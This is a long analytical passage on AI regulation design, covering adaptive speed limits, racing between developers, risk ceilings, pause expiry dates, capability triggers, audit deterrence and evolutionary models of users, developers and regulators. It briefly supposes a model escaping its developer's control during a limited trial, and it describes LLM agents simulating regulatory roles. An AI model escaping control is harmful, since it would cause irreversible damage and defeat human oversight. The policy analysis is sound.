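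If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year. A rule that takes a year to write will therefore apply to models with horizons about eight times longer than when drafting began. Suppose the seven developers start drafting when the best model can complete two-hour tasks, and they choose test tasks that take an expert up to four hours. When the rule takes effect a year later, the best model can complete 16-hour tasks. Every leading model now passes all the test tasks, so the results no longer help an evaluator tell which models are more dangerous.

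Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and accounting standards every three or six months. At the same pace, horizons grow by a factor of about 1.7 between quarterly reviews and 2.8 between half-yearly ones. These figures are rough, as METR, the research organisation behind the measure, considers its results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a horizon eight times as long is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous.

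The AI Act took far longer than a year. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and the proposal did not deal well with models that serve thousands of uses at once. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) argues that Uuk's own organisation (the Future of Life Institute) and others had pointed out this gap by August 2021, and that the negotiators filled it before they reached agreement in December 2023. Uuk is responding to critics, who often say that ChatGPT took the negotiators by surprise in late 2022.

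Uuk is right that a long negotiation gives negotiators time to correct their mistakes. But the code took another 19 months, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect more than four years after the original proposal. The detail came too late for other parts of the Act. Mondaq lists missing technical standards among the problems that the 2026 amendments address, and the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses.

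Some requirements go out of date much more slowly than others. A duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours makes sense whether a model can work alone for two hours or two weeks, so the seven developers could write it as a specific rule now. A list of cyberattack tasks may be out of date within months, so for testing they could adopt a general standard now and let evaluators choose and replace the tasks. They would still have to pay for evaluators who keep up with the models, because an evaluator whose knowledge is a year old will apply even a well-written standard badly.

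## How strict should rules be while the risks are uncertain?

Evaluators often have to judge a model before anyone knows how dangerous it is. A strict rule may then delay a harmless model, and a lenient rule may let a developer release a dangerous one that nobody can take back.

Suppose a new technology is worth +10 to society if it is safe and −20 if it is unsafe, with a 30 per cent chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If people wait one period, they learn whether it is safe and release it only if it is, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. A benefit that arrives one period later is worth only 0.9 times as much today (the discount factor), so waiting is worth 6.3.

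Now suppose developer D receives the whole benefit but bears only a quarter of the harm.

| | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 1 | 6.3 |
| D, with no rivals | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| D, if rivals take half its market while it waits | 5.5 | 3.15 |

D overvalues an early release, but without rivals it would still wait. Competition removes its reason to wait, and a loss of 13 per cent of its market is enough to do this. If a rule made all seven developers wait, their market shares would stay the same and D would gain, getting 6.3 instead of 5.5.

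Competition has this effect because D does not bear most of the harm. If D bore all of it, releasing now would be worth only 1 to D, and it would wait even if waiting meant losing half its market.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In this example, people learn more simply because time passes, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call learning by waiting in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). While developers hold back, researchers can study existing models and slow side effects can appear. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies regulation when people learn this way.

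People can also learn by developing a technology further or using it more widely, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call learning by doing. They place work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) and by Joshua Gans (2025) in this group. If this is the only way to learn, people learn nothing from a delay. In the example, society would face the same gamble one period later, when it would be worth only 0.9.

A small trial does much better. Suppose a developer releases the technology to a tenth of its users, which produces a tenth of the benefit or harm and reveals whether the technology is safe. The trial itself is worth 0.1, and releasing the rest next period if the technology is safe adds 5.7, for a total of about 5.8. The best policy is therefore to hold back completely if people can learn about the risk by waiting, and to start a small trial at once if they can learn only through use. Rule-makers who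 agree on the size of the risk may still disagree about whether to wait, because they disagree about how people will learn more.

The trial is attractive only if its harm is small too. A model that escapes its developer's control may do as much damage after a release to a tenth of users as after a full one. In that case the trial plan is worth only about 0.4, less than releasing everything now.

The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other. Koh and Sanguanmoo give the example of a side effect that appears only when people have used a technology widely for long enough, so neither a brief wide release nor a long small trial would reveal it.

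### A cap that moves with the evidence

A regulator rarely knows which kind of learning matters more, or how much a developer has already learned in private. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a policy that works well despite this. In their model, one firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. Scaling up benefits society if the technology is good and harms it if the technology is bad. The firm agrees with society about which outcomes are better, but it cares less about losses or more about gains, as D does. The firm knows everything the regulator knows and possibly more.

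In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any amount of scaling. It judges each policy by its worst case, which is the result for society when the firm's private learning and preferences are the least favourable for that policy. Their first theorem is that no policy has a better worst case than an adaptive speed limit. This limit caps how far the firm may scale up in each period, and the regulator revises it as evidence arrives.

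The regulator sets the cap at the level to which it would scale up the technology if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The firm pays nothing for scaling up to that level and may not go beyond it. In the trial example, the cap would be a tenth of users in the first period, and all users in the second if the results were good.

No policy can guarantee more than this, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case the regulator can do no better than control the technology directly. The harder part of the proof is showing that the firm's private knowledge never makes the result worse. The firm is more eager than society to scale up, so if it stops below the cap, it either has learned something bad or has reason to wait for more information, and society benefits from its restraint.

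### Why a little evidence can be dangerous

A more flexible policy might let a developer continue as long as its own tests are encouraging. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains how this can fail under weak optimism, a condition in which the evidence is good enough for the developer to continue but not good enough for society to want it to.

With the payoffs used above, a release is worthwhile for society only if the chance of harm is below 33 per cent, but it is worthwhile for D if the chance is below 67 per cent. Suppose the chance is 70 per cent. With no further evidence, D does not release the model and nobody is harmed. Suppose instead that D runs a test that detects a quarter of dangerous models and never rejects a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 64 per cent, so D releases it. On average, society loses 7.5 because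 D ran the test. A cap on the chance of harm, set at society's threshold of 33 per cent, would have stopped the release.

Weak optimism is especially likely when disasters are rare and very large, because each month without one makes the technology look a little safer. In a 2025 version of the same paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this to an argument by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that gradual release is the best way to make an AI system safe. They respond that the possibility of learning should reassure people only if strict regulation is also in place.

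Koh and Sanguanmoo write that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature, because more powerful systems have since caused no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. But by their own argument, a run of scaling without a disaster produces weak optimism. It lowers the estimated risk, but the letter could still have been right given what people knew in 2023.

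A tax on scaling has a different weakness. It can persuade a developer to stop when the technology is good, and it may not stop a weakly optimistic developer unless it rises steeply enough. Making developers pay for the harm afterwards is more promising. In the opening example, D would wait, even if waiting lost it half its market, if it had to bear at least 12.8 of the 20 units of harm. But Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a company's liability is limited and that harm may become clear only in the distant future, so liability only narrows the gap between the developer's interest and society's.

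A rule-maker who knows a lot about how developers learn may find a policy that works better on average than the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend using the worst case to guide policy on risky technologies because the worst case there is both plausible and very bad. They do not think it is usually a good guide.

### Will the regulator keep to its own rule?

Developers have to believe that a regulator will still apply its policy when the time comes. Economists call a policy time-consistent if its maker still has reason to follow it then. Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause was not time-consistent, because the company no longer saw enough reason to pause once a rival was close.

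Koh and Sanguanmoo describe three ways in which a regulator can lose its reason to follow a policy. First, a firm can manipulate the regulator. Suppose the regulator taxes scaling. A firm that has found no danger may still stop work to make the tax look too harsh, because it expects the regulator to cut the tax rather than lose a useful technology. Second, the regulator may learn that the kind of firm it designed the tax for does not exist, so the tax no longer makes sense. Third, once a firm has scaled up a long way, carrying out an earlier threat may help nobody.

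The second theorem in *Technology Speed Limits* shows that, when the technology can have only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best worst-case guarantee. After any sequence of events, no other policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. D gains nothing by stalling under the cap, because when a firm is keener on the technology than society is but still stops early, the regulator infers that it, too, would want to stop and has no reason to offer better terms.

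The theorem assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same. But a government that comes to depend on tax revenue from AI, or a new government with different priorities, may lift the cap even though the evidence has not changed.

### From one firm to seven

Both theorems concern a single firm. The formal model in *Robust Technology Regulation* has one regulator and one firm, and the paper mentions rivalry only as one possible reason why the firm accepts more risk than society wants. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe *Robust Technology Regulation* as covering several AI firms with different attitudes to risk, but not competition between them.

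The cap can therefore handle a developer that competition has made reckless, but seven separate caps may work less well than one. Suppose seven developers each run a trial at a tenth of full scale, when one trial would have taught everyone just as much. The group has then scaled up to seven tenths before learning the truth, and the value of the trial plan falls from 5.8 to 2.6. To prevent this, the regulator could cap the group's total and divide it among the developers, who would all want the largest share. It could instead allow only one trial and require the developer to publish the results, but that developer would gain a head start.

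A developer may also stop below the cap for reasons unrelated to danger. G may have run out of money, or may be waiting for A to find out whether customers want the product, so the regulator can no longer treat an early stop as a sign that the technology is dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh model two rivals without a cap. As in their model of pacing, a disaster would end both firms' profits, but here each firm scales up until it decides to stop for good. A firm continues if the proportional gain in profit from a further step exceeds the added risk of disaster. For example, it would take a step that raised future profits by 4 per cent and added a 3 per cent risk. In this model, competing firms take the technology at least as far as a single firm would.

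If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster occurs, because neither expects the other to follow in time if it stops. When each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to achieve, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

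An enforceable cap would spare the developers this problem. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the cap is enforceable, by making the penalty for exceeding it infinite. They leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve.

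### Ceilings and deadlines

A rule-maker has to choose what to fix in advance and what to leave uncertain. The table compares the adaptive speed limit with four alternatives.

| Rule | What it fixes | What remains uncertain | What inspectors must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive speed limit | How far developers may scale up this period | Later limits | The scale of each technology |
| Risk ceiling | The greatest danger allowed in any month | The length of the delay | The danger itself |
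| Fixed shares of computing power | The dates of new models | The danger | What developers use their computing power for |
| Pause with an expiry date | The length of the pause | The danger when it ends | Whether development has stopped |
| Capability trigger | The ability that brings safeguards into force | The date when they start | What the best models can do |

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both safety and speed. A risk ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month. A development deadline limits how many months any stage of progress may be delayed, so that a rival outside the rules cannot overtake developers who follow them. Both promises depend on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

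Gan starts from the racing model's scenario, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. The risk ceiling is about 5 per cent a month for three developers together, and the deadline allows a year's delay, so development may last 30 months. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times to meet the ceiling. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of a developer's computing power, so the whole task takes at least 17 months.

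That fits within 30 months only if safety research is about as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57 per cent as productive, no policy would let a regulator keep both promises, so a regulator that cannot rule this out should not make both.

Gan also constructs a policy that keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. A developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the path takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the developer puts the rest into safety. If safety research is 69 per cent as productive as assumed, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent.

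Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services and receive nothing for the first 30 months. Few companies could survive that without outside money, a problem the model leaves out. If the regulator knew that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, it could require only 7.5 months of initial research. Customers would then lose 4.1 per cent over five years, though still about half of the first two years' services. Better evidence about safety research would therefore let the regulator keep the same ceiling with a much lighter rule.

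A regulator that cannot guarantee both a ceiling on danger and a limit on delay has to decide which matters more. In Gan's scenario, enforcing the ceiling by slowing development causes a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Fixing the shares of computing power for customers and safety research keeps the delay at 12 months in all these cases, but the danger varies. If safety research achieved nothing, this slower schedule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would be exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

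A monthly ceiling can also sound stricter than it is. If the danger stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the total probability of catastrophe would be 77 per cent. It is much lower in the simulations because the danger is usually well below the ceiling. A limit on the total risk over the period would address the public's main concern more directly, but that risk would be just as hard to measure.

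Gan notes that in surveys, AI researchers give a much lower probability of comparable outcomes, with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is not needed for the more general lesson that a strict ceiling requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge, and therefore of time.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a rule unless somebody renews it. This can make a strict rule easier to accept when the evidence is weak, because its supporters will have to defend it again once people know more.

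An expiry date also changes who can block a decision. Suppose five of the seven developers must agree to any change. If a pause has no expiry date, any three developers can keep it in place by voting against repeal. If the pause expires unless five developers vote to renew it, any three can end it by refusing. This helps the developers that expect to gain most from racing, because they can wait for the pause to expire instead of finding five votes to repeal it.

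Computing power can also build up during a pause. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, so a developer would have four times as much after a year. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power could lead to very fast progress once an international agreement ends.

Such a surge is not always harmful in Gan's model. Even if nobody learns anything during it, a one-year pause at the start of the scenario lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer later moves through the dangerous stages faster. The same pause raises the probability if it begins after about month 13, when existing models are already dangerous. But the model assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly danger it creates. If the danger more than doubles, even an early pause could raise the probability of catastrophe.

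A rule-maker can reduce this risk by raising a cap in steps after the expiry date. Developers would still know when the strictest limit ends, and evaluators would have time to examine each new stage.

### Triggers

A capability trigger, such as a rule that takes effect once any model breaks into a protected test network, avoids burdening harmless models. But rapid AI progress may leave too little time to respond.

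In Gan's scenario, a developer takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three months to cover the rest. At full speed, it breaches the risk ceiling in month 13, so a trigger at the halfway point would come two months too late. By month 16, a pause with safety research at its usual level would add more danger than it removed, because the existing model would already be very dangerous and little of the development path would remain to make safer.

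The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for testing and adding safeguards. Suppose the danger begins when models can complete 16-hour tasks, and that length doubles every four months. If testing takes two months and adding safeguards takes another two, the trigger must be eight hours. If the two steps take eight months in total, it must be four hours. A slow regulator therefore needs a stricter trigger than a fast one, even if they agree on when the danger begins.

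A trigger can also loosen a rule. The seven developers could agree in advance which results would let them relax a cap, such as two independent evaluations that found no way to bypass a safeguard. Without such a condition, a precautionary rule could last indefinitely because nobody had specified how much evidence would be enough to relax it.

### The case for speed

Waiting can prevent a disaster, but it also reduces the value of a safe technology. In the opening example, each period of delay removes a tenth of the value that remains. If the chance of harm is 30 per cent, society does better to wait up to 18 periods to find out whether the technology is safe than to release it now. If the chance is 10 per cent, the limit is two periods. Below about 5 per cent, even one period of waiting does more harm than good. A long delay therefore requires good reason to think that the risk is substantial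 and that somebody will learn about it in the meantime.

The case for speed is stronger when people can learn whether a technology is safe only by using it. Suppose the chance of harm is 40 per cent. A full release is then worth −2, and a rule-maker looking only at present evidence would ban the technology. But a trial at a tenth of full scale, followed by a full release if the technology is safe, is worth about 4.7. A ban would lose this value and prevent anyone from finding out that the ban was a mistake.

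More capable models may also help researchers learn faster. Gan considers a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario and half of the early knowledge becomes useless for later models. The best time to start a one-year pause then moves from the beginning to month 9. Pausing at month 9 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. If only the productivity rises, pausing immediately is still best. In this scenario, waiting for better research tools gains little and leaves earlier models unprotected.

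Rivals outside the rules are another reason for speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A pause longer than that might only change which country builds the dangerous model. This is a reason to limit a pause by one country, but a much weaker objection to a pause that includes the rival.

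These arguments support limited use and short delays more than unrestricted release. A developer can collect most of the evidence from a small trial if the harm from the trial is small and reversible. If the harm can spread or cannot be undone, such as harm from releasing model weights that anyone can copy, the first trial may itself cause a disaster.

### When a rule should be hard to amend

An adaptive cap is of little use if changing it takes two years. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that the limit should move only when the regulator's own beliefs about safety change. This suggests that a rule should be quick to amend when the likely reason is new evidence, and difficult to amend when the likely reason is pressure or a temptation to break a promise.

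The seven developers could let evaluators adjust the level of a cap every three months, within a range the developers have agreed on. Changing that range, or the kinds of evidence that count, should require a larger majority. Otherwise, a group of developers that disliked a result could change what counts as evidence. This arrangement works only if the evaluators have enough expertise to learn something in three months. If they learn nothing, frequent revisions give lobbyists more chances to influence the cap without making the public safer.

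Some promises should be especially hard to withdraw. Suppose the regulator promises not to punish developers that report a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. Once D has reported one, the regulator may be tempted to punish D as a warning to others. If the regulator can easily break its promise, D will expect it to and stay silent. The promise would need legal protection that the regulator could not remove by itself.

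Requiring more votes to relax a rule than to tighten it is even more justified for a cap than for a test, because developers may be unable to undo what they have done. In the opening example, society loses 1 if a safe technology is delayed for one period and 20 if an unsafe one is released. But after ten periods, the loss from delay has grown to about 6.5. A group that makes its rules hard to relax should therefore vote regularly on whether to relax them, so that a cautious decision does not become permanent through neglect.

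Developers can tighten a rule quickly if the change is temporary. The seven developers might let the chief evaluator lower the cap immediately for 60 days and require five votes to keep it there. The evaluator could then act before the evidence was complete, and a mistaken reduction would restrict the developers for 60 days at most. The developers could also require new evidence for each reduction, so that the evaluator couldn't repeat the same one every 60 days.

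## What happens when developers learn to work around a rule?

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit holds because they make the penalty for exceeding it infinite. Real penalties are finite and inspectors miss some breaches, so a developer can weigh the gain from a breach against the expected penalty. It can also look for ways to follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

### Detection and penalties

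A breach is unprofitable when the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. In the payoff table for developers A and B, going fast earns a developer 2 more than being careful, whatever the other does, so the expected penalty must exceed 2. If inspectors detect one breach in four, the penalty must exceed 8, which is everything a developer earns by going fast while the other is careful. If they detect one in ten, it must exceed 20. A company that would go bankrupt at 10 has no more reason to fear a fine of 20 than a fine of 10, so no fine will deter it at that rate of detection.

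*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a second loss to the fine in this condition and concludes that detection matters more than the size of the fine. Suppose the fine is 8, a developer found in breach also loses 4 in business, and inspectors detect one breach in four. The expected loss is 3. Doubling the fine raises it to 5, but doubling the detection rate raises it to 6, because that also doubles the expected loss of business.

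The same work gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. One audit has a 32 per cent chance of finding a given fault, and three yearly audits have a 69 per cent chance. If the company gains 2 units once from the fault, a penalty of 3 is enough to deter it over three audits, while a single audit requires a penalty of more than 6. But if the company gains 2 units every year until somebody finds the fault, the penalty must still be more than 6 over three audits, because the company's gain grows along with its risk of being caught.

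Better targeting helps in both cases. If the auditor knows that any fault will be in one of ten controls, the same eight inspections find it 64 per cent of the time. However, a developer that learns which ten controls the auditor favours can neglect the others, so some inspections should remain random.

Secrecy about inspections can also weaken deterrence. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out that people who can't observe the audit rate respond to the rate they believe in, which may be lower than the real one. If inspectors catch one breach in four but developers expect them to catch one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20 instead of 8 to deter them. An inspectorate can avoid this by publishing how often it inspects without saying when.

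Very severe penalties could save money on inspections because they can deter breaches that are rarely caught. If inspectors caught only one breach in a hundred, a penalty of 250 would still deter a breach that gains a developer 2, since the expected penalty would be 2.5. The same paper limits the penalty because an inspector who bears none of the harm from false accusations would otherwise choose extremely rare inspections and extremely severe penalties, and one mistaken finding could then ruin a careful developer.

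### When inspectors respond too

So far we have assumed that the inspector audits at a fixed rate. If the inspector instead decides each time whether an audit is worth the effort, heavier penalties may leave the number of breaches unchanged. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the paradox of penalties.

Suppose an inspector loses 1 unit by auditing and gains 5 by catching a breach. Auditing is worthwhile for her only if developers break the rule more than 20 per cent of the time. She audits less when breaches are rarer, which makes them attractive again, and more when they are more common. The breach rate therefore settles at 20 per cent. If a developer gains 2 from a breach and faces a penalty of 8 when caught, the audit rate settles at 25 per cent. If the legislature doubles the penalty to 16, the audit rate falls to 12.5 per cent and developers still break the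 rule 20 per cent of the time.

In this example, halving the cost of an audit would halve the breach rate, and so would doubling the value to the inspector of catching a breach. The result is less certain outside this simple game. Later researchers have disputed whether it holds when the parties meet repeatedly or when there are more of them, and some have found that rewarding inspectors can have unexpected effects.

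A fixed commitment avoids the paradox. If the law requires an effective audit of one release in three, a penalty of 8 gives an expected loss of about 2.7, which is enough to deter every breach. The inspector will then find no breaches and be tempted to skip audits, so someone else must make sure she does them.

### Two warnings about past data

The deterrence condition assumes that a developer responds to a rule once, by either obeying or disobeying it. Two ideas from economics explain why a developer may do more than that, and why past data are a poor guide to how it will respond.

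Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 while writing about monetary policy, originally held that a pattern in past data tends to break down once somebody tries to use it for control (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Suppose evaluators notice that developers who spend more hours testing have fewer incidents, so they require 500 hours of testing for each model. Before the rule, developers who tested for long hours were looking for faults. A developer who tests to satisfy the rule can choose the easiest 500 hours, and the number of hours then stops predicting the number of incidents.

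Measures can still be useful even if developers learn to work around them. Manheim and Garrabrant describe how a measure at first helps people improve a system, then becomes ineffective or harmful as they optimize for it further. A requirement of 50 hours might catch careless developers without leading developers to compete on the number of hours.

In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship observed under one policy may depend on that policy, so analysts can't safely use it to predict what would happen under another. Suppose developers currently report nine in ten of the dangerous abilities they find in their models, and reporting has no consequences for them. If a rule-maker starts suspending the release of every reported model, developers have a reason to report less, and even to search less. A forecast that assumed the old reporting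 rate would fail, even though the data behind it were accurate, because the new rule changed the behaviour that produced them.

Lucas's critique leaves more room for prediction than Goodhart's law does. A forecaster can try to model what developers want and what they can do, then use that model to predict how they will respond to the new rule. The simulations described below take this approach, though their designers have to invent most of the numbers.

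Other industries provide real cases. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution fully only during the test. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. A less deliberate case involved British hospitals, which had targets for waiting times in emergency departments. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Explaining Goodhart's Law*, patients ended up waiting in ambulances instead. That source is a think tank's polemical blog post, so it is weak evidence of how often this happened, but the example shows how an organisation can meet a target by moving the problem somewhere it isn't measured.

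### Ways around a rule

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) predicts that regulated companies may respond to a rule by reducing their formal exposure to it without reducing the harm, shifting work to another organisation or country, leaving customers with the risk, or replacing a regulated practice with a less visible one. The paper gives no data on how common these responses are, but it points out that they don't require bad faith. A company under competitive pressure will look for the cheapest way to comply, which may do little for safety.

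Developers may be able to work around rules that apply only above a threshold of computing power. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) discusses a developer that improves an existing model with further training instead of training a new one from scratch. Each round of training may stay below the threshold even though the total exceeds it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such further training typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for the original training. Casper and colleagues' proposal to count everything that goes into the final system would cover cases where the total exceeds the threshold, but not cases where a small amount of extra training makes a model much more dangerous. Researchers have worked out these possibilities from the wording of the rules, and they are not evidence that a developer has done this.

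Developers can also work around a rule by misreporting their conduct, because a company usually knows more than its inspector about when and how it is being checked. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate a company that reports on its conduct 12 times and an auditor who checks four of the reports. If the company knows which four, it can report honestly in those and exaggerate in the rest, and the auditor never finds out. If the auditor picks the four at random and keeps the choice private, the auditor catches the company in all 30 runs, whether the company exaggerates every time or tries to guess the schedule.

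Random timing doesn't help when a report is based on too few cases. The margin of error is then so wide that an auditor can miss a false claim however often they look. Burnat and Davidson find that requiring a minimum number of cases solves this in their simulation, but it also flags honest companies that have few cases to report. Their simulated companies follow fixed scripts and have no profits to maximise, so the results can be used to identify weaknesses in an audit but not to estimate how many companies would exploit them. They cite an earlier audit of social media platforms' reports to an EU database, which found inconsistencies but did not establish whether any were deliberate.

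A rule for one company can also backfire by changing what another company does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts the model for a particular use. In one example, a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone makes the finished product less safe than no requirement would. Suppose the developer puts in 6 units of safety work and the specialist 2. If the law requires 3 from the specialist, the developer may rely on this and cut its own work to 4, so the total falls from 8 to 7. Regulating only the developer slightly improves safety in the paper's example. That favours placing duties on the seven developers as well as on the firms that build products from their models.

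### Users, developers and regulators

How well a rule works also depends on whether its enforcers have a reason to enforce it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) examines this with an evolutionary model of users, developers and regulators, in which each encounter involves one of each. The table gives the amounts used in many of the paper's calculations.

| Group | Choice | Gains and costs |
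|---|---|---|
| Users | Adopt an AI system or refuse it | 4 from a safe system, less from an unsafe one (possibly a loss), 0 from refusing |
| Developers | Build safely or unsafely | 4 if the user adopts; safety costs 0.5; an enforcing regulator takes 1.5 from an unsafe developer |
| Regulators | Enforce the rules or not | 4 if the user adopts; enforcement costs 0.5 and punishing a developer another 0.5 |

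Members of each group tend to copy the strategies that earn more within that group, as in Han and colleagues' models of races. Occasionally a member tries a strategy at random, which lets an abandoned strategy return.

In the basic version, a regulator receives the same income whether or not it enforces the rules, so it always saves money by doing nothing, and enforcement dies out. Developers gain from building safely only if the fine they avoid exceeds the cost of safety. When all users adopt AI, that requires more than a third of regulators to enforce the rules. Once enforcement has gone, unsafe development takes over, and a larger fine on developers doesn't prevent this because no regulator imposes it. Users then stop adopting AI if unsafe systems harm them, but keep using it if those systems are still somewhat useful.

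One of the two remedies Alalawi and colleagues examine is a government reward for regulators that catch unsafe developers. If the reward exceeds the cost of punishment by 1.5 and every user adopts AI, regulators gain from enforcing as long as more than a third of developers are unsafe. The reward restores some safety, but as developers become safer, regulators have fewer unsafe ones to catch and stop enforcing. Unsafe developers then return, and the cycle repeats. If unsafe systems do users net harm, the simulated users never adopt AI, so the reward has no effect.

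The other remedy is to let users see how well a regulator performs and refuse any system whose regulator has a bad reputation. A lax regulator then loses the income of 4 that it receives when users adopt a system. Even when all developers are safe, the regulator still gains from enforcement if more than an eighth of users respond to reputation. This breaks the cycle, because the regulator's reward no longer depends on finding somebody to punish. But conditional trust works only when enforcement costs less than the income it protects, so it fails if enforcement costs 5. Conditional trust can even reduce the use of systems that were risky but still useful.

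Alalawi and colleagues suggest making reputation visible through a register that shows which evaluations apply to which models. They also suggest that evaluators publish their experiment plans in advance, so outsiders can judge how careful the evaluators were.

The argument fits a private certifier better than a government agency. A certifier loses business when customers stop trusting its certificates, while an agency usually gets its budget from a legislature. More importantly, the users in the model care only about what a system does to them. The public therefore cannot rely on them to punish weak enforcement of rules against harming strangers, just as it cannot rely on competition for customers to prevent that harm.

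### Paying for vigilance

A government can design regulators' pay so that it doesn't disappear when enforcement succeeds. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, compare two ways of paying private regulators that AI companies must hire. Under a bounty, the government pays only when a regulator catches an unsafe company. Under what they call a vigilant incentive, the government pays unless it finds that the regulator missed something it should have detected.

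In the model, a regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection, and companies see its choice before deciding how safe to be. Suppose good detection costs 1, the payment is 3, and companies behave safely only when detection is good. Under the bounty, a regulator that invests catches nobody, so it ends up 1 worse off than one that doesn't invest. Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator that invests earns 3 and keeps 2 after paying for detection. One that doesn't invest misses unsafe companies and earns nothing if the government notices.

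The government therefore needs enough expertise to discover what private regulators missed. Faults that soon affect customers are much easier to discover than a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used. The government could test the regulators by re-examining a random sample of the models they approved. Bova and colleagues also warn that generous payments can lead to too much regulation where the risk is low.

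### Language models play the three roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the same three roles to AI agents. In each game, three copies of one language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, received a description of the payoffs and chose independently. Games lasted either one round or ten.

Letting users respond to a regulator's reputation had different effects with the two models. In single rounds, it made the GPT-4o agents more trusting and more compliant. With Mistral Large, it led to distrust, unsafe development and no enforcement, even when enforcement cost little. Over ten rounds, the Mistral agents mostly trusted and complied, while the GPT-4o developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so.

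The paper suggests that the agents may have mixed the payoffs with impressions of real regulators from their training data, but it does not test this explanation. Since replacing one language model with another can reverse the result, the experiment is very weak evidence of how companies or officials would behave. Newer models have also replaced both of the models used. The experiment is more useful as a warning against letting an AI agent choose a regulatory policy based on such simulations.

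### Checking again and again

Customers use an AI system many times and can learn from what happens. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), trust means checking less often. A customer might always adopt the system, never adopt it, or check every time and stop adopting it after a bad experience. A customer might also start checking less often after three good rounds, or after three bad ones while staying away from the system. Each developer builds only safe systems or only unsafe ones.

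When users check, safety can be more profitable for developers even if the penalty for being unsafe is small. A developer earns 4 from each round in which a user adopts, and safety costs it 0.5. Suppose the penalty is only 0.1. If users always adopt, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round and a safe one 3.5. If users check, the unsafe developer makes one sale in ten rounds and averages 0.39 per round, while the safe one still earns 3.5. With these figures, developers earn more by being safe if at least about 11 per cent of users check and the rest always adopt.

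Each user would rather leave the checking to others, so the outcome depends on how much checking reduces a user's payoff. When the reduction is small, developers in the simulation quickly become safe. When it is 0.5 per round, safety rises and collapses in cycles, because users check less when developers are safe and developers exploit this. When it is 1, users stop checking, developers become unsafe, and users then leave.

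Bashir and colleagues find three possible long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that nearly everyone uses, and safe systems that nearly everyone uses. The third is stable when the penalty is larger than the cost of safety. Users who learn by trial and error sustain safety at somewhat higher checking costs, because they occasionally experiment and some continue to check. When the simulated agents experimented ten times as often as in the main case, 56 per cent of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2.

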